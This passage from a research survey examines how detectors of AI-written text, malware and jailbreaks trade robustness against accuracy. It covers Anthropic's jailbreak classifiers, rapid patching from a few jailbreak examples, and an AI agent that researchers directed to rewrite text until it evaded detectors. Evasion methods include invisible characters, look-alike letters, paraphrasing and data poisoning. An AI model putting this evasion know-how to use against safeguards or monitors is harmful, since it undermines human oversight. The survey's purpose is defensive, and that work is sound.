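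The study concludes that the added measurements make detectors more robust to new AI models but sharpen the trade-off between catching AI text and correctly passing human text. Its evidence is two detectors that made very different errors on M4. The detector built on the language model BERT correctly passed 93% of human texts but caught only 13% of Llama texts and 30% of Bloomz texts. The detector built on DeBERTa caught 95% of Llama texts and 80% of Bloomz texts but passed only 69% of human texts.

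However, both detectors had the added measurements, so the contrast reflects the underlying language model and the threshold. The study's comparison of BERT with and without the measurements is more informative, and it shows that adding them improved the trade-off. Weighted by the number of texts in each subject area, the results imply that the share of human texts passed rose from about 86% to 93%, while the share of AI texts caught fell from about 75% to 73%.

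Most of the 30 measurements may also be redundant. A version of the DeBERTa detector that used only the readability measurements had an average balanced accuracy of 83.2% on M4, the same as the full detector's average over five training runs. (Balanced accuracy is the mean of the shares of human and AI texts that a detector gets right.) Combining signals did not keep the false-positive rate steady when the data changed. The best full version wrongly flagged 1% of human answers in the familiar collection and 44% of human texts in a large outside collection.

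### Guarding a chatbot

Anthropic combines detectors in its Claude models' safeguards to stop *jailbreaks*, which are requests worded so that a chatbot gives help it would normally refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one classifier that checks requests before they reach the model and another that checks the answer as the model writes it. Either can stop the exchange, so an attacker has to get past both. The classifiers learned from artificial examples that language models produced from written rules about permitted and forbidden content.

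Outsiders spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to defeat an early version, but none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that would extract detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions. That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. An improved version raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In a public challenge in February 2025, one participant found a universal jailbreak for the improved version.

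Both classifiers could also miss harm that is apparent only when a request and its answer are read together, since each can look harmless alone. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore introduced a classifier that reads the answer along with the conversation that led to it. Running this classifier on everything would take too much compute, so a lighter screen examines all traffic and passes on only the suspicious exchanges. The researchers also combined ordinary classifiers with *linear probes*, simple detectors that read the model's internal activations. The probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations.

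This system uses about a fortieth of the compute that the new classifier needs on its own, and it refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of further attempts to break it, testers found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

These are among the most demanding tests of any ensemble discussed here, because people kept adapting their attacks to the system. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, with attackers it recruited, and the results don't show how much of the protection came from combining detectors and how much from using better ones. The new design also depends heavily on its screen, because an attacker whose exchange isn't flagged there never faces the stronger classifier.

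## When do these defences lose accuracy on ordinary data?

An early version of Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Worst-case training made most of the Android malware detectors less accurate on unaltered apps, while Tau-Anchor, which detects AI-generated political video, showed no clear loss. Such losses can have four causes, which call for different remedies.

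| Cause | What happens | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded evidence | The detector stops using features that help on ordinary data, because an evader could change them | The loss remains however much data the makers collect | Features that separate targets from innocent inputs more clearly |
| Too little data or too small a model | The detector withstands attacks on its training examples but does much worse on new inputs, or can't fit even the training examples | The loss shrinks with more data or a larger model | More examples, including unlabelled ones, or a larger model |
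| Missing ordinary examples | The detector trains only on disguised targets | It misses undisguised targets | Undisguised targets in the training data |
| A threshold that no longer fits | Ordinary inputs get different scores in use from those in testing | The false-positive rate in use differs from the one in testing | Cleaning the inputs or resetting the threshold |

### Discarding evidence that an evader could fake

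Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which robustness always costs accuracy. It translates easily into detection. Let $y$ be $+1$ for a target and $-1$ for an innocent input. Each input has one strong feature, which equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. It also has many weak features,

$$x_i=\eta\,y+\text{noise}_i$$

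where the noise is independent for each feature and has a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and $\eta$ is 0.03. The sign of any one weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time, but averaging them shrinks the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore relies on the average, which is much more accurate than the strong feature.

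If the evader disguises targets by lowering every weak feature by 0.06, the average moves from about 0.03 to about −0.03, and the detector misses 99.9% of them. Each change is tiny compared with the noise and far too small to flip the strong feature. A detector that uses only the strong feature catches 95% of targets, disguised or not, but its false-positive rate is 5% instead of 0.1%.

No cleverer combination of features avoids this cost. Consider inputs whose strong feature suggests a target and whose weak features suggest an innocent input. In ordinary data, 5% of innocent inputs look like this. After the evader's changes, 95% of targets look exactly the same. If the detector flags a share $a$ of these inputs, its false-positive rate is at least $0.05a$ and it catches about $0.95a$ of the disguised targets, so

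$$\text{true-positive rate on disguised targets}\;\le\;19\times\text{false-positive rate}$$

The other 5% of disguised targets look innocent in every feature, as do 95% of innocent inputs, so flagging inputs that look innocent would lower the ratio of detected targets to false positives. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector can catch at most 19% of disguised targets.

Tsipras and colleagues prove the equivalent result for an attacker who alters inputs of both classes. A classifier that gets 99% of unaltered inputs right gets at most 19% right under attack, and one that gets 96% right gets at most 76%. More data can't raise these limits, because they come from the problem itself.

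A similar pattern appeared in real images when linear classifiers were trained to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels only weakly related to the digit, while adversarial training gave them none. Ordinary training on the strongly related pixels alone also produced a robust classifier. Adding more pixels raised accuracy on unaltered digits but reduced robustness.

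*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 image classifiers and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. According to its fitted curve, the change needed to fool a classifier with 80% accuracy is about a third as large as the change needed to fool one with 60% accuracy. One suggested reason is that a classifier has to be sensitive to small details to tell one breed of dog from another, and an attacker can exploit that sensitivity.

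The monotonic malware detectors described earlier also lose accuracy because they ignore evidence that an evader could fake.

### When robustness need not cost anything

The example depends on disguised targets looking exactly like some innocent inputs. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) showed that a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust if the classes are far enough apart.

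Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart and the attacker can move an input by less than $r$. Take an input $x$ and its altered version $x'$. Then

$$d(x',\text{ own class})<r\qquad\text{and}\qquad d(x',\text{ any other class})>2r-r=r$$

so a classifier that picks the class with the nearest member always gets the right answer.

Yang and colleagues checked whether real images satisfy this condition. In CIFAR-10, the usual attack changes each pixel by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Any two training images from different categories differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel, nearly seven times as much. For the house numbers in SVHN, after the researchers removed three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257, the smallest such difference was 0.094, about three times the attacker's limit. Handwritten digits and a subset of ImageNet also satisfied the condition.

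This doesn't contradict the result of Tsipras and colleagues. In their example, the classes overlap because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the noise has no limit. Yang and colleagues argue that the classes in image datasets don't overlap, and therefore that the loss of accuracy in image classifiers comes from current training methods.

Yang and colleagues measured distances only between images in these collections, and other images may lie closer together. The classifier in their proof also requires a complete list of the possible members of each class. So the result shows that a good classifier could exist, but not how to train one. As a proof of concept, they built networks that were both accurate and robust on some of these collections.

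Detectors often face something closer to the overlapping case. An evader who can rewrite a whole text or add any amount of code has a much larger threat set than one who changes pixels slightly. Better features can reduce the overlap, as they did when Herzog and colleagues used all Android app features instead of a fixed list.

### Too little data or too small a model

If image classes really are far apart, closeness between classes can't explain why adversarial training makes image classifiers less accurate. The CIFAR-10 results of Yang and colleagues suggest that limited training data is the cause. The table shows accuracy on training images and on new ones. The attack is ten-step PGD, so a stronger attack might lower the accuracies in the last two columns.

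| Training | Training images, unaltered | New images, unaltered | Training images, attacked | New images, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 93.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 99.8% | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% |

The adversarially trained network classified its training images almost perfectly without an attack and nearly as well under one. The conflict between accuracy and robustness appeared only on new images. If the network had been giving up useful evidence because the classes overlapped, it should have performed poorly on the training images too, unless it memorised them.

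Their results on handwritten digits show the effect of a model's size. They used TRADES, a training method from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. It starts from the identity

$$\text{errors under attack}=\text{errors without an attack}+\text{boundary errors}$$

where a boundary error is an input that the classifier gets right until an attacker pushes it across the boundary. TRADES lets the makers choose how much weight to give to preventing boundary errors. With a high weight, accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.2% to 97.5% in a small network, but was 99.6% in a larger one, slightly above the 99.5% from ordinary training. The small network got only 97.5% of its training digits right, so it lacked the capacity to fit them while staying robust.

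Limited data can reduce accuracy even when every training example is correct. Suppose the correct score of an input is its second feature, so the true weights are (0, 1). A program that always uses the smallest weights that fit its data starts at (0, 0). It then trains on an altered input with features (1, 1) and the correct score, 1. The smallest weights that fit are (0.5, 0.5), which brings the second weight closer to its true value but moves the first away from it. If ordinary inputs vary mainly in their first feature, the program becomes less accurate on them.

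Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, explain the trade-off in terms of limited data and study a remedy called robust self-training. An ordinary model first labels extra unlabelled inputs, and the robust model then trains on these as well. In the example, the ordinary model with weights (0, 0) would give a typical input (1, 0) a score of 0. The only weights that fit both this input and the altered one are (0, 1), which is the true rule. They prove that robust self-training removes the trade-off in linear regression without noise. This setting is much simpler than a neural network, so the proof shows that limited data can cause the loss of accuracy, but not that it does so in any particular detector.

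Yang and colleagues tested a version of robust self-training without unlabelled data, and it reached only 84% to 85% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one part, worked better. On images of house numbers, adding dropout to TRADES raised accuracy on unaltered images from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. Ordinary training with dropout reached 96.7% on unaltered images. Dropout helped much less on CIFAR-10, where a gap of more than seven points remained.

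Raghunathan and colleagues describe another analysis from 2020 in which, for a weak attacker, the accuracy gap first grows with more training data and then shrinks until it disappears. This may explain a finding by Tsipras and colleagues that seems to conflict with the idea that limited data causes the loss. With few training images, adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered images, especially handwritten digits, presumably because the altered copies served as extra data. As they added training images, the benefit shrank and then became a loss. Their experiments may have covered only the range where the gap grows.

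Later work on images also supports the data explanation. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) attributes the problem to the difficulty of learning robust classifiers that do well on new inputs. It uses networks whose output can never change by more than their input does, which gives a guaranteed lower limit on accuracy under attack that doesn't depend on how hard an attacker searched.

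### Leaving ordinary examples out of training

As set out earlier, the training aim for an attack-tuned detector averages over a list of known strategies, which normally includes leaving the input alone. In *MASH*, Gu, Li and Hu (2026) tested a defence trained without unaltered AI text. Their tool, also called MASH, rewrites AI text in a more human style. They retrained a detector on 1,000 human texts and 1,000 AI texts that MASH had rewritten.

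| Type of text | Accuracy on unaltered text, before | Accuracy on unaltered text, after | Rewritten texts that evaded, before | Rewritten texts that evaded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 99.7% | 30.6% | 95% | 1% |
| Reuters news | 99.9% | 99.9% | 73% | 0% |
| Creative writing | 99.1% | 87.3% | 90% | 1% |
| Humanities | 99.4% | 95.4% | 87% | 12% |
| Social science | 99.0% | 83.8% | 98% | 0% |
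| Science and engineering | 99.6% | 87.8% | 100% | 0% |

After retraining, the detector's accuracy on unaltered text fell by an average of 18.7 percentage points. Most of that drop came from the essays, and without them the average loss was 8.6 points. The detector had probably learned to recognise the writing patterns MASH produces, which unaltered AI text lacks.

Gu and colleagues don't say how many of the new errors were missed AI texts and how many were human texts wrongly flagged. If half the essays were human-written, a detector that labelled every essay human would still score 50%. The lower score on essays means that either the test contained many more AI essays than human ones, or the detector also flagged human essays.

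Losses were smallest on Reuters news and humanities text, the two kinds of text on which MASH had been least successful. Perhaps MASH's rewrites of these texts stayed closer to ordinary AI text, so a detector trained on the rewrites still learned to recognise both. Six kinds of text are too few to settle this.

This defence is attack-tuned because it trains on the output of a single tool. Attack-tuned detectors, like evasion-agnostic ones, can therefore lose accuracy on ordinary data. Galat and Rizoiu's retrained detector, also attack-tuned, apparently lost accuracy on undisguised AI text.

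*DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept unaltered text in the training data and found no such loss. Its 1.55 million training texts were half human-written and half AI-written. About a third came from RAID, a public collection that contains each text in its original form and in altered versions, for example with look-alike letters from other alphabets or added invisible characters.

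For comparison, they trained the same model on data in which software had first undone these character-level changes. This made the altered copies identical to the originals, so removing duplicates deleted the copies. The table shows the share of AI texts each detector caught on RAID's official test at a false-positive rate of 1%, with the test texts left uncleaned.

| Training data | Unaltered AI text caught | All AI text caught, altered and unaltered |
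|---|---|---|
| Without the character-level alterations | 95.3% | 79.5% |
| With them | 97.2% | 93.8% |

Training on the altered copies made the detector much more robust and slightly increased its detection of unaltered text. That increase means little, since three training runs of one configuration differed by up to 10.7 points on this test. Average accuracy on other collections hardly changed, although it fell by about two points on one and rose by one point on another.

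Training on more altered text did not always improve detection. When Mady and colleagues trained on all of RAID, which gave them about six times as many altered examples, detection rose by half a point on RAID's test but fell from 92.0% to 88.6% on MAGE, a collection without these alterations.

Comparing the two studies suggests that training a detector on disguised targets should still include ordinary ones, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove this. MASH rewrites whole texts, while most of the benefit for Mady and colleagues' detector came from two character-level alterations. Gu and colleagues had 2,000 training texts and Mady and colleagues had 1.55 million, so limited data could explain part of the MASH result.

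Mady and colleagues' data also included altered human text. In the MASH defence, every rewritten text was AI-written, so signs of rewriting perfectly predicted the label. In RAID, human and AI texts had undergone the same alterations, so the alterations were much less useful for telling them apart.

Retraining the MASH detector twice, once with unaltered AI text and once without, while keeping everything else the same, would directly test how that text affects accuracy on ordinary data. Results from images suggest that including it might not prevent all of the lost accuracy. When Tsipras and colleagues put unaltered images into every batch of adversarial training, accuracy on unaltered images still fell as the attacker became stronger.

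### When the threshold no longer fits

A detector can also lose accuracy without retraining. Its makers set the threshold using one set of innocent inputs, but the innocent inputs it receives in use may score higher and be wrongly flagged.

Detectors can lose accuracy on text from unfamiliar subject areas, even when no one is trying to evade them. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a standard language model as a detector on nine of the ten subject areas in MAGE and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each area. They report that it confidently labelled a majority of human texts from the unfamiliar areas as AI-written. Many of these texts scored close to 1, as the AI texts did, so raising the threshold would not have solved the problem.

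A detector can have a high AUROC on a new collection of texts and still miss most of the AI texts at a low false-positive rate. One detector trained on the MIRAGE collection had an AUROC of 0.920 on the FAID collection, but caught only 4% of AI texts there at a false-positive rate of 1%. Training on several collections together helped but left a large gap. Using a few labelled examples from the new subject area also recovered part of the loss.

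Innocent edits, such as correcting grammar, reformatting a document or pasting text that contains invisible characters, can also shift scores. Most robustness tests don't cover this, because they alter only the AI text and compare it with untouched human writing. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, applied the same alterations to both kinds of text.

They tested nine detectors on texts from RAID and from DetectRL, another public collection. The RAID sample had 1,440 human and 720 AI texts, each in its original form and with 11 alterations. The DetectRL sample was the same size, with seven alterations. They used half of the unaltered human texts to set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of them. On the other half, the average false-positive rates were close to that target, at 1.1% on RAID and 0.9% on DetectRL.

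Write $H$ and $M$ for the scores of unaltered human and AI texts, and $H_a$ and $M_a$ for their scores after alteration $a$. The usual test and the two-sided test then measure

$$\text{AUROC}(H,\,M_a)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{AUROC}(H_a,\,M_a)$$

The table shows results on RAID after Shill and Nandi inserted invisible characters. The log-likelihood detector scores a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, and the log-rank detector uses a closely related measure.

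| Detector | AUROC, no alteration | AUROC, only AI text altered | AUROC, both altered | Altered AI text flagged | Altered human text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 95% | 98% |
| Log-rank | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 79% | 81% |
| Binoculars | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 80% | 62% |
| Lastde | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 22% | 10% |
| RADAR | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0% | 0% |
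| RoBERTa | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0% | 0% |

With this alteration, log-likelihood flags nearly every text that contains the invisible characters, whoever wrote it, although it looks like a perfect detector in the usual test. On a scale where unaltered human texts score 0 and unaltered AI texts score 1, the alteration raises human texts to 2.3 and AI texts to 2.4 in one of Shill and Nandi's examples. Both scores are far above the threshold and almost impossible to tell apart. This is probably because the repeated invisible characters are easy for a language model to predict, and these detectors classify predictable text as AI-written.

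The threshold caused the opposite problem for RADAR and RoBERTa, two detectors trained on examples. They flagged none of the altered texts, whether written by humans or AI.

The results on DetectRL were worse. Log-likelihood and log-rank flagged all 1,440 human texts with invisible characters, Lastde flagged 68% and Binoculars 31%. RADAR flagged 37% of human texts that software had translated into another language and back, although its AUROC on the usual test rose from 0.921 to 0.956 when texts were translated this way.

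Across both collections, the usual test showed a statistically significant gain in AUROC for 31 of the 162 combinations of detector and alteration. When Shill and Nandi altered the human text too, none of the 162 showed a significant gain and 93 showed a significant loss.

A change that improves a detector's accuracy on unaltered texts can also make it wrongly flag more human texts. Fast-DetectGPT uses a language model to compare a text's probability with that of similar wordings. Replacing a small model with a stronger pair raised its AUROC on unaltered RAID texts from 0.828 to 0.854. However, with the stronger pair it flagged 99.9% of human texts containing invisible characters, up from 2%.

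The tests behind these figures inserted so many invisible characters that almost no three-character sequence from the original survived. A pasted document might contain only a few, so the figures don't estimate how often detectors wrongly flag people's writing in ordinary use. On RAID, no detector flagged more than 2% of human texts after milder edits (spelling mistakes, changed capitals, extra spaces, deleted articles or British spellings in place of American ones). After paraphrasing with DIPPER, Binoculars flagged 14% of human texts and one version of Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20%. Whether these count as false positives is debatable, because an AI model had rewritten the texts.

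Text length can also affect scores. When Shill and Nandi cut texts to 50 words, RADAR caught 74% of the AI texts, up from 24%, but it also flagged 61% of the human texts. Binoculars stayed stable at every length, so an operator who checks short messages could avoid much of this problem by using it instead.

A tester who sets a new threshold for each alteration will never see any of these false positives, because the new threshold removes them.

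### What cleaning the text can restore

Some alterations are easy to undo before the text is run through a detector. Shill and Nandi removed invisible characters, replaced look-alike letters using a list of 47 substitutions, reduced repeated spaces to one, and converted unusual character forms to standard ones. They kept the original thresholds.

| Alteration | What cleaning restored |
|---|---|
| Invisible characters | 97% of texts exactly, and every detector's original performance |
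| Look-alike letters | 86% to 103% of the original detection rate on RAID |
| Extra spaces | 90% to 100% of the original detection rate |
| Synonyms | Nothing |
| Paraphrasing | Nothing |

Cleaning also removed nearly all of the false positives. When invisible characters were inserted into human texts, the log-likelihood detector flagged 98.5% of the texts before cleaning and 1% after. On DetectRL, cleaning restored only 16% to 91% of detection after the look-alike alteration, because DetectRL's version of that alteration also changes words.

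A more thorough clean-up was worse for ordinary data. The full Unicode list of look-alikes, which has 1,861 entries, removed 98% of the substituted characters on RAID, compared with 62% for the short list. But it also changed 15% of unaltered texts, compared with 3% for the short list, and made four of the nine detectors flag more unaltered human texts. The short list alone did not make any of the detectors flag more of these texts.

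Mady and colleagues found the same benefit in a trained detector, but only when they cleaned the texts being tested. A detector that had never trained on character-level alterations caught 11% of AI texts with look-alike letters and 1% of those with invisible characters. Cleaning the test texts let detectors catch both kinds as often as unaltered AI text. On two collections without these alterations, results with and without cleaning were the same to four decimal places. Cleaning the training data did harm because it deleted the altered examples, so they recommend training on the original data and cleaning only the texts being checked.

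Synonym swaps are harder to defend against because the altered text contains nothing unusual to remove. Replacing about a fifth of the words reduced the share of AI texts that Binoculars caught from 74% to 30%. The swaps didn't make the detectors flag more human texts, since rarer words make any text look more human to a detector based on probability. Detection fell much less for RADAR and RoBERTa, which learn from examples, but at this threshold they caught only about a quarter of AI texts even before the swaps.

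Shill and Nandi also tried paraphrasing every text before scoring it, hoping to overwrite any changes made to evade detection. On 100 human and 100 unaltered AI texts, this lowered Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.81, because the paraphraser replaced much of the original author's style with its own.

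## When is fast updating better than preparing for unknown strategies?

Making a detector evasion-agnostic often lowers its accuracy on ordinary data, even when nobody is trying anything new. Developers could instead tune a detector to known attacks and patch it whenever a new strategy appears. If they notice the strategy quickly and need only a few examples of it, the detector is weak for only a short time. They also don't have to guess what evaders will do next. The hardened Android malware detectors were built on a wrong guess and lost nearly all their protection once attackers had new code fragments.

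### A break-even calculation

Take two invented detectors. The attack-tuned one catches 99% of attacks that use known strategies and 30% of those that use new ones. The evasion-agnostic one catches 92% of both. If a share $q$ of attacks uses new strategies, the tuned detector catches

$$0.99(1-q)+0.30q=0.99-0.69q$$

This equals 0.92 when $q$ is $0.07/0.69$, or about 10%. The agnostic detector therefore catches more attacks only if more than about a tenth of them use new strategies.

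False alarms move this point. Suppose there are 99 ordinary inputs for every attack, and the agnostic detector's false-positive rate is one percentage point higher. It then raises 0.99 extra false alarms per attack. If a false alarm costs a tenth as much as a missed attack, the extra alarms cost as much as 0.099 misses, and the break-even share is

$$q^*=\frac{0.07+0.099}{0.69}\approx 0.245$$

or about 25%. If attacks are ten times rarer, the extra false alarms cost as much as one miss per attack, and the agnostic detector isn't worth having even if every attack is new. If a false alarm costs only a hundredth of a miss, the break-even share falls to about 12%.

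Patching lowers $q$ by turning new strategies into known ones. How much it lowers $q$ depends on how many examples a patch needs, how long it takes, and how it affects the rest of the detector.

### Patching from a single example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024, *Rapid Response*) ran an early test of this approach on jailbreaks. They updated a defence using a few successful examples of each of six jailbreak strategies, then tried new attacks on it. Some attacks used the same strategies as the examples, and others used variants the defence had not seen, such as a different way of encoding a request.

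Their best method retrains a guard, a language model that checks each request before the chatbot receives it.

1. Another language model writes up to 1,000 imitations of the observed jailbreaks for each strategy, aimed at other harmful requests.
2. The guard trains on the observed jailbreaks, the imitations and a set of harmless requests.
3. The makers set the threshold so that the guard refuses about as many requests as it did before.

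After an update using one example of each strategy, the success rate of attacks fell by 99.6% for those strategies and by 93.6% for their variants, averaged over three chatbots. These are relative reductions, so if half of the attacks in each group had succeeded before the update, 0.2% of attacks using the original strategies and 3.2% of the variants would succeed after it.

Much of the improvement came from the imitations. Without them, an average of 12% of attacks still succeeded across both kinds of test, compared with about 1.3% when the guard trained on the full set. Another method, which had a language model write text patterns to block, also needed only one example to cut the success rate of attacks using seen strategies more than 15-fold, but it did considerably worse on variants.

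All five methods that Peng and colleagues tried made the system refuse more harmless requests, though the increase was minimal for the retrained guard. That guard's harmless training examples came from WildChat, the collection of real chatbot requests they also used to measure refusals, so the increase might be larger on other traffic.

This is strong evidence that a few examples can be enough to block a strategy and its close relatives. But Peng and colleagues chose the variants in advance, and nobody searched for a way past the updated guard. They acknowledge that evaders who knew how the updates worked might design strategies to exploit them. The experiment measured how many examples a patch needs, but not how long it takes to find the first one.

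### Jailbreaks over ten months

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated February to December 2023. A detector trained only on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

Retraining the detector every week on its own verdicts, without any new human labels, cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This was about as good as weekly retraining with a human label for every earlier request.

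Strategies in this collection evidently changed slowly. With the invented figures above, a 5.5% miss rate would mean that about 6.5% of attacks were new, below even the lower break-even point. However, Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector. They also simulated some of the dates by sampling jailbreaks according to their popularity on a website, so the real pace of change may have differed.

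Self-training fails on a completely new kind of attack, because a detector that labels a new jailbreak harmless then trains on that mistake. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second detector that needs no training. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the question it accompanies, combines the jailbreak with other questions known to be harmful, and checks whether the chatbot answers them. A general-purpose jailbreak has to work on many questions, so an evader can't easily give up the property this test detects.

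At a false-positive rate of 1%, the second detector missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, while the self-training one missed 0.2%. But the second detector caught some machine-generated jailbreaks that the self-training one missed. It raises too many false alarms to supply training labels automatically, so Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert human analysts to new strategies. An evasion-agnostic detector can thus help developers see when a tuned detector needs patching.

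### Readjusting to text as it arrives

A detector could also adapt before anyone has identified the new strategy. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) tried this with AI-written text in *Hitting a Moving Target*. They argue that an ordinary detector is at a disadvantage because, once it is released, an evader can keep rewriting a text until it passes. Their detector retrains on the texts it has to judge, so it adapts after the evader has finished rewriting. Researchers call this *test-time adaptation*.

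The method needs a collection of text known to be human and a batch of incoming text without labels. If $H$ is the known human text and $U$ is the batch, the aim is

$$\min_f\;\Pr_{x\in U}\big(f\text{ passes }x\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{x\in H}\big(f\text{ passes }x\big)=1$$

which means flagging as much of the batch as possible without flagging any known human text.

Suppose the batch has 1,000 sentences, of which people wrote 250. If these resemble the known human text, a detector that passes all the known human text also passes all 250, and any other sentence it passes must be AI-written. Among such detectors, the one that passes the fewest sentences makes no mistakes, provided some detector can fully separate human from AI text. We can choose this detector without knowing how the evader disguised the AI text.

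The method estimates what share of the batch is human-written, sets aside that share of the sentences, choosing the most human-looking ones, and treats the rest as AI-written. It trains a detector on these provisional labels, then repeats the process with the improved detector. Each detector takes about 20 minutes to train on one graphics chip.

Ren and colleagues used abstracts of scientific papers from 2020 and AI-written versions of them. They gave the detector 4,000 human abstracts and built the batch from another 4,000 human abstracts and their AI versions. AI-written sentences made up 75% of the batch. To simulate an evader, they had an AI coding agent revise a set of rewriting instructions until most of the rewritten text got past a chosen detector.

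Pangram, a commercial detector, caught 96.0% of plain AI abstracts but only 27.0% of those rewritten to evade it. The adapting detector caught 93.3% of the rewritten text, but this comparison favors the adapting detector because the evader had aimed the rewriting at Pangram.

The later rounds were fairer. In each, the evader targeted the latest version of a detector, and Ren and colleagues compared the adapting detector with an ordinary one that was built on the same small language model and trained on labelled examples from earlier rounds. The table's last column follows from the accuracies they report.

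| Detector | Text | AI text caught | Human text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | Plain AI abstracts | 96.0% | About 0% |
| Pangram | Abstracts rewritten to evade Pangram | 27.0% | 0% |
| Ordinary detector, last round | Sentences rewritten to evade it | 49.2% | About 11% |
| Adapting detector, last round | Sentences rewritten to evade its previous version | 99% | About 10% |

Retraining the ordinary detector made evasion harder without preventing it. The agent needed 10 sets of instructions to beat Pangram, then 15 and 35 to beat successive versions of the ordinary detector.

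The adapting detector's 10% false-positive rate is a serious drawback. If there are 99 ordinary inputs per attack and a false alarm does a tenth as much harm as a miss, ten extra percentage points of false positives do as much harm as 0.99 misses per attack, which would outweigh almost any gain in detection. Pangram judged whole abstracts while the other detectors judged single sentences, so combining their verdicts over a long document would probably lower the rate. Ren and colleagues also didn't tune the threshold for a low false-positive rate.

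### What the adapting detector depends on

Unlike a teacher with one essay to check, a company that checks thousands of texts a day has a batch, but AI text may be a small part of it. If 200 of 20,000 sentences (1%) are AI text, overestimating the AI share by one percentage point would mislabel 200 human sentences. Ren and colleagues varied the number of AI sentences in the batch and found that the batch method needed fairly few to catch far more AI text than the ordinary detector did. However, for that test they reported only how much AI text the method caught, not how much human text it flagged.

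The evasions in the batch also resembled each other, because one AI model wrote all the disguised text from at most a few sets of instructions. Ren and colleagues expect adaptation to work when many people use the same models and humanizers, which is plausible for student essays. If a hundred evaders each used a different method, the batch would contain only a few examples of each. The experiment didn't test this case.

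Human and AI text must also remain separable. If $\text{TV}$ is the total variation distance between them, which is 0 when the two kinds of text are statistically identical and 1 when they never overlap, then

$$\text{balanced accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{1+\text{TV}}{2}$$

for every detector, however it trains. At a distance of 0.2, no detector can exceed 60%. In these experiments, detectors could separate the two almost perfectly, even one sentence at a time, once they had trained on the right kind of text. Imitation may be harder. Ren and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Pangram caught only 3% of text from AI models that had trained on a particular author's work, but they didn't test their own detector on such text.

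The human text in the batch must resemble the known human text. Otherwise, unfamiliar human writing looks like a new evasion strategy, and training pushes the detector to flag it. Ren and colleagues handle changes in human writing by swapping the roles, so that the detector starts from known AI text instead of known human text. An ordinary detector trained on abstracts from 2010 correctly passed 86% of human sentences from 2010 but 73% from 2020, while the swapped version passed about 90% for both years. However, the swapped version caught less AI text, and they didn't test changes in human and AI writing together.

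The evading agent attacked a frozen version of the detector from the previous round, and the detector then retrained on a batch that included the results, so the agent never optimised against the detector while it was adapting. Without those results in the batch, the agent could beat the detector. Ren and colleagues argue that a constantly changing target would be even harder to beat, which may be true for this kind of search. But an evader who understood the method could make the disguised texts less alike or plant misleading text in the batch. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that such planting, known as data poisoning, might work.

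### Adding new attacks without forgetting old ones

Patching a detector for a new strategy can weaken it against old ones, which matters because old attacks come back. *SEED* (2026), a paper on malware detection with few labels, notes that malware families often persist, evolve and reappear.

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, studied this problem in image classifiers. They set a different standard for the period just after a new attack appears. Let $L(t)$ be the average loss at time $t$ when each image undergoes the most damaging of the attacks known by then. The classifier should satisfy

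$$L(t)\le\begin{cases}\delta_{\text{unknown}} & \text{if the makers learned of a new attack within the last }\Delta t\\ \delta_{\text{known}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\delta_{\text{known}}$ is the smaller limit and $\Delta t$ is the grace period for a patch. The worst-case training methods described earlier need no grace period but struggle to meet the smaller limit. Training a new classifier on every known attack can do better but takes a long time.

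Their method starts with adversarial training on the first attack, then briefly trains the same classifier further whenever a new one appears. Both stages add a penalty to the loss,

$$\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\;\max_{x'\in N(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert$$

where $h$ gives the classifier's raw scores for each category, $m$ is the number of images and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. It discourages the classifier from changing its scores much when an attack alters an image. Dai and colleagues prove that the difference in loss between two attacks is limited by how far each can move these scores, plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows.

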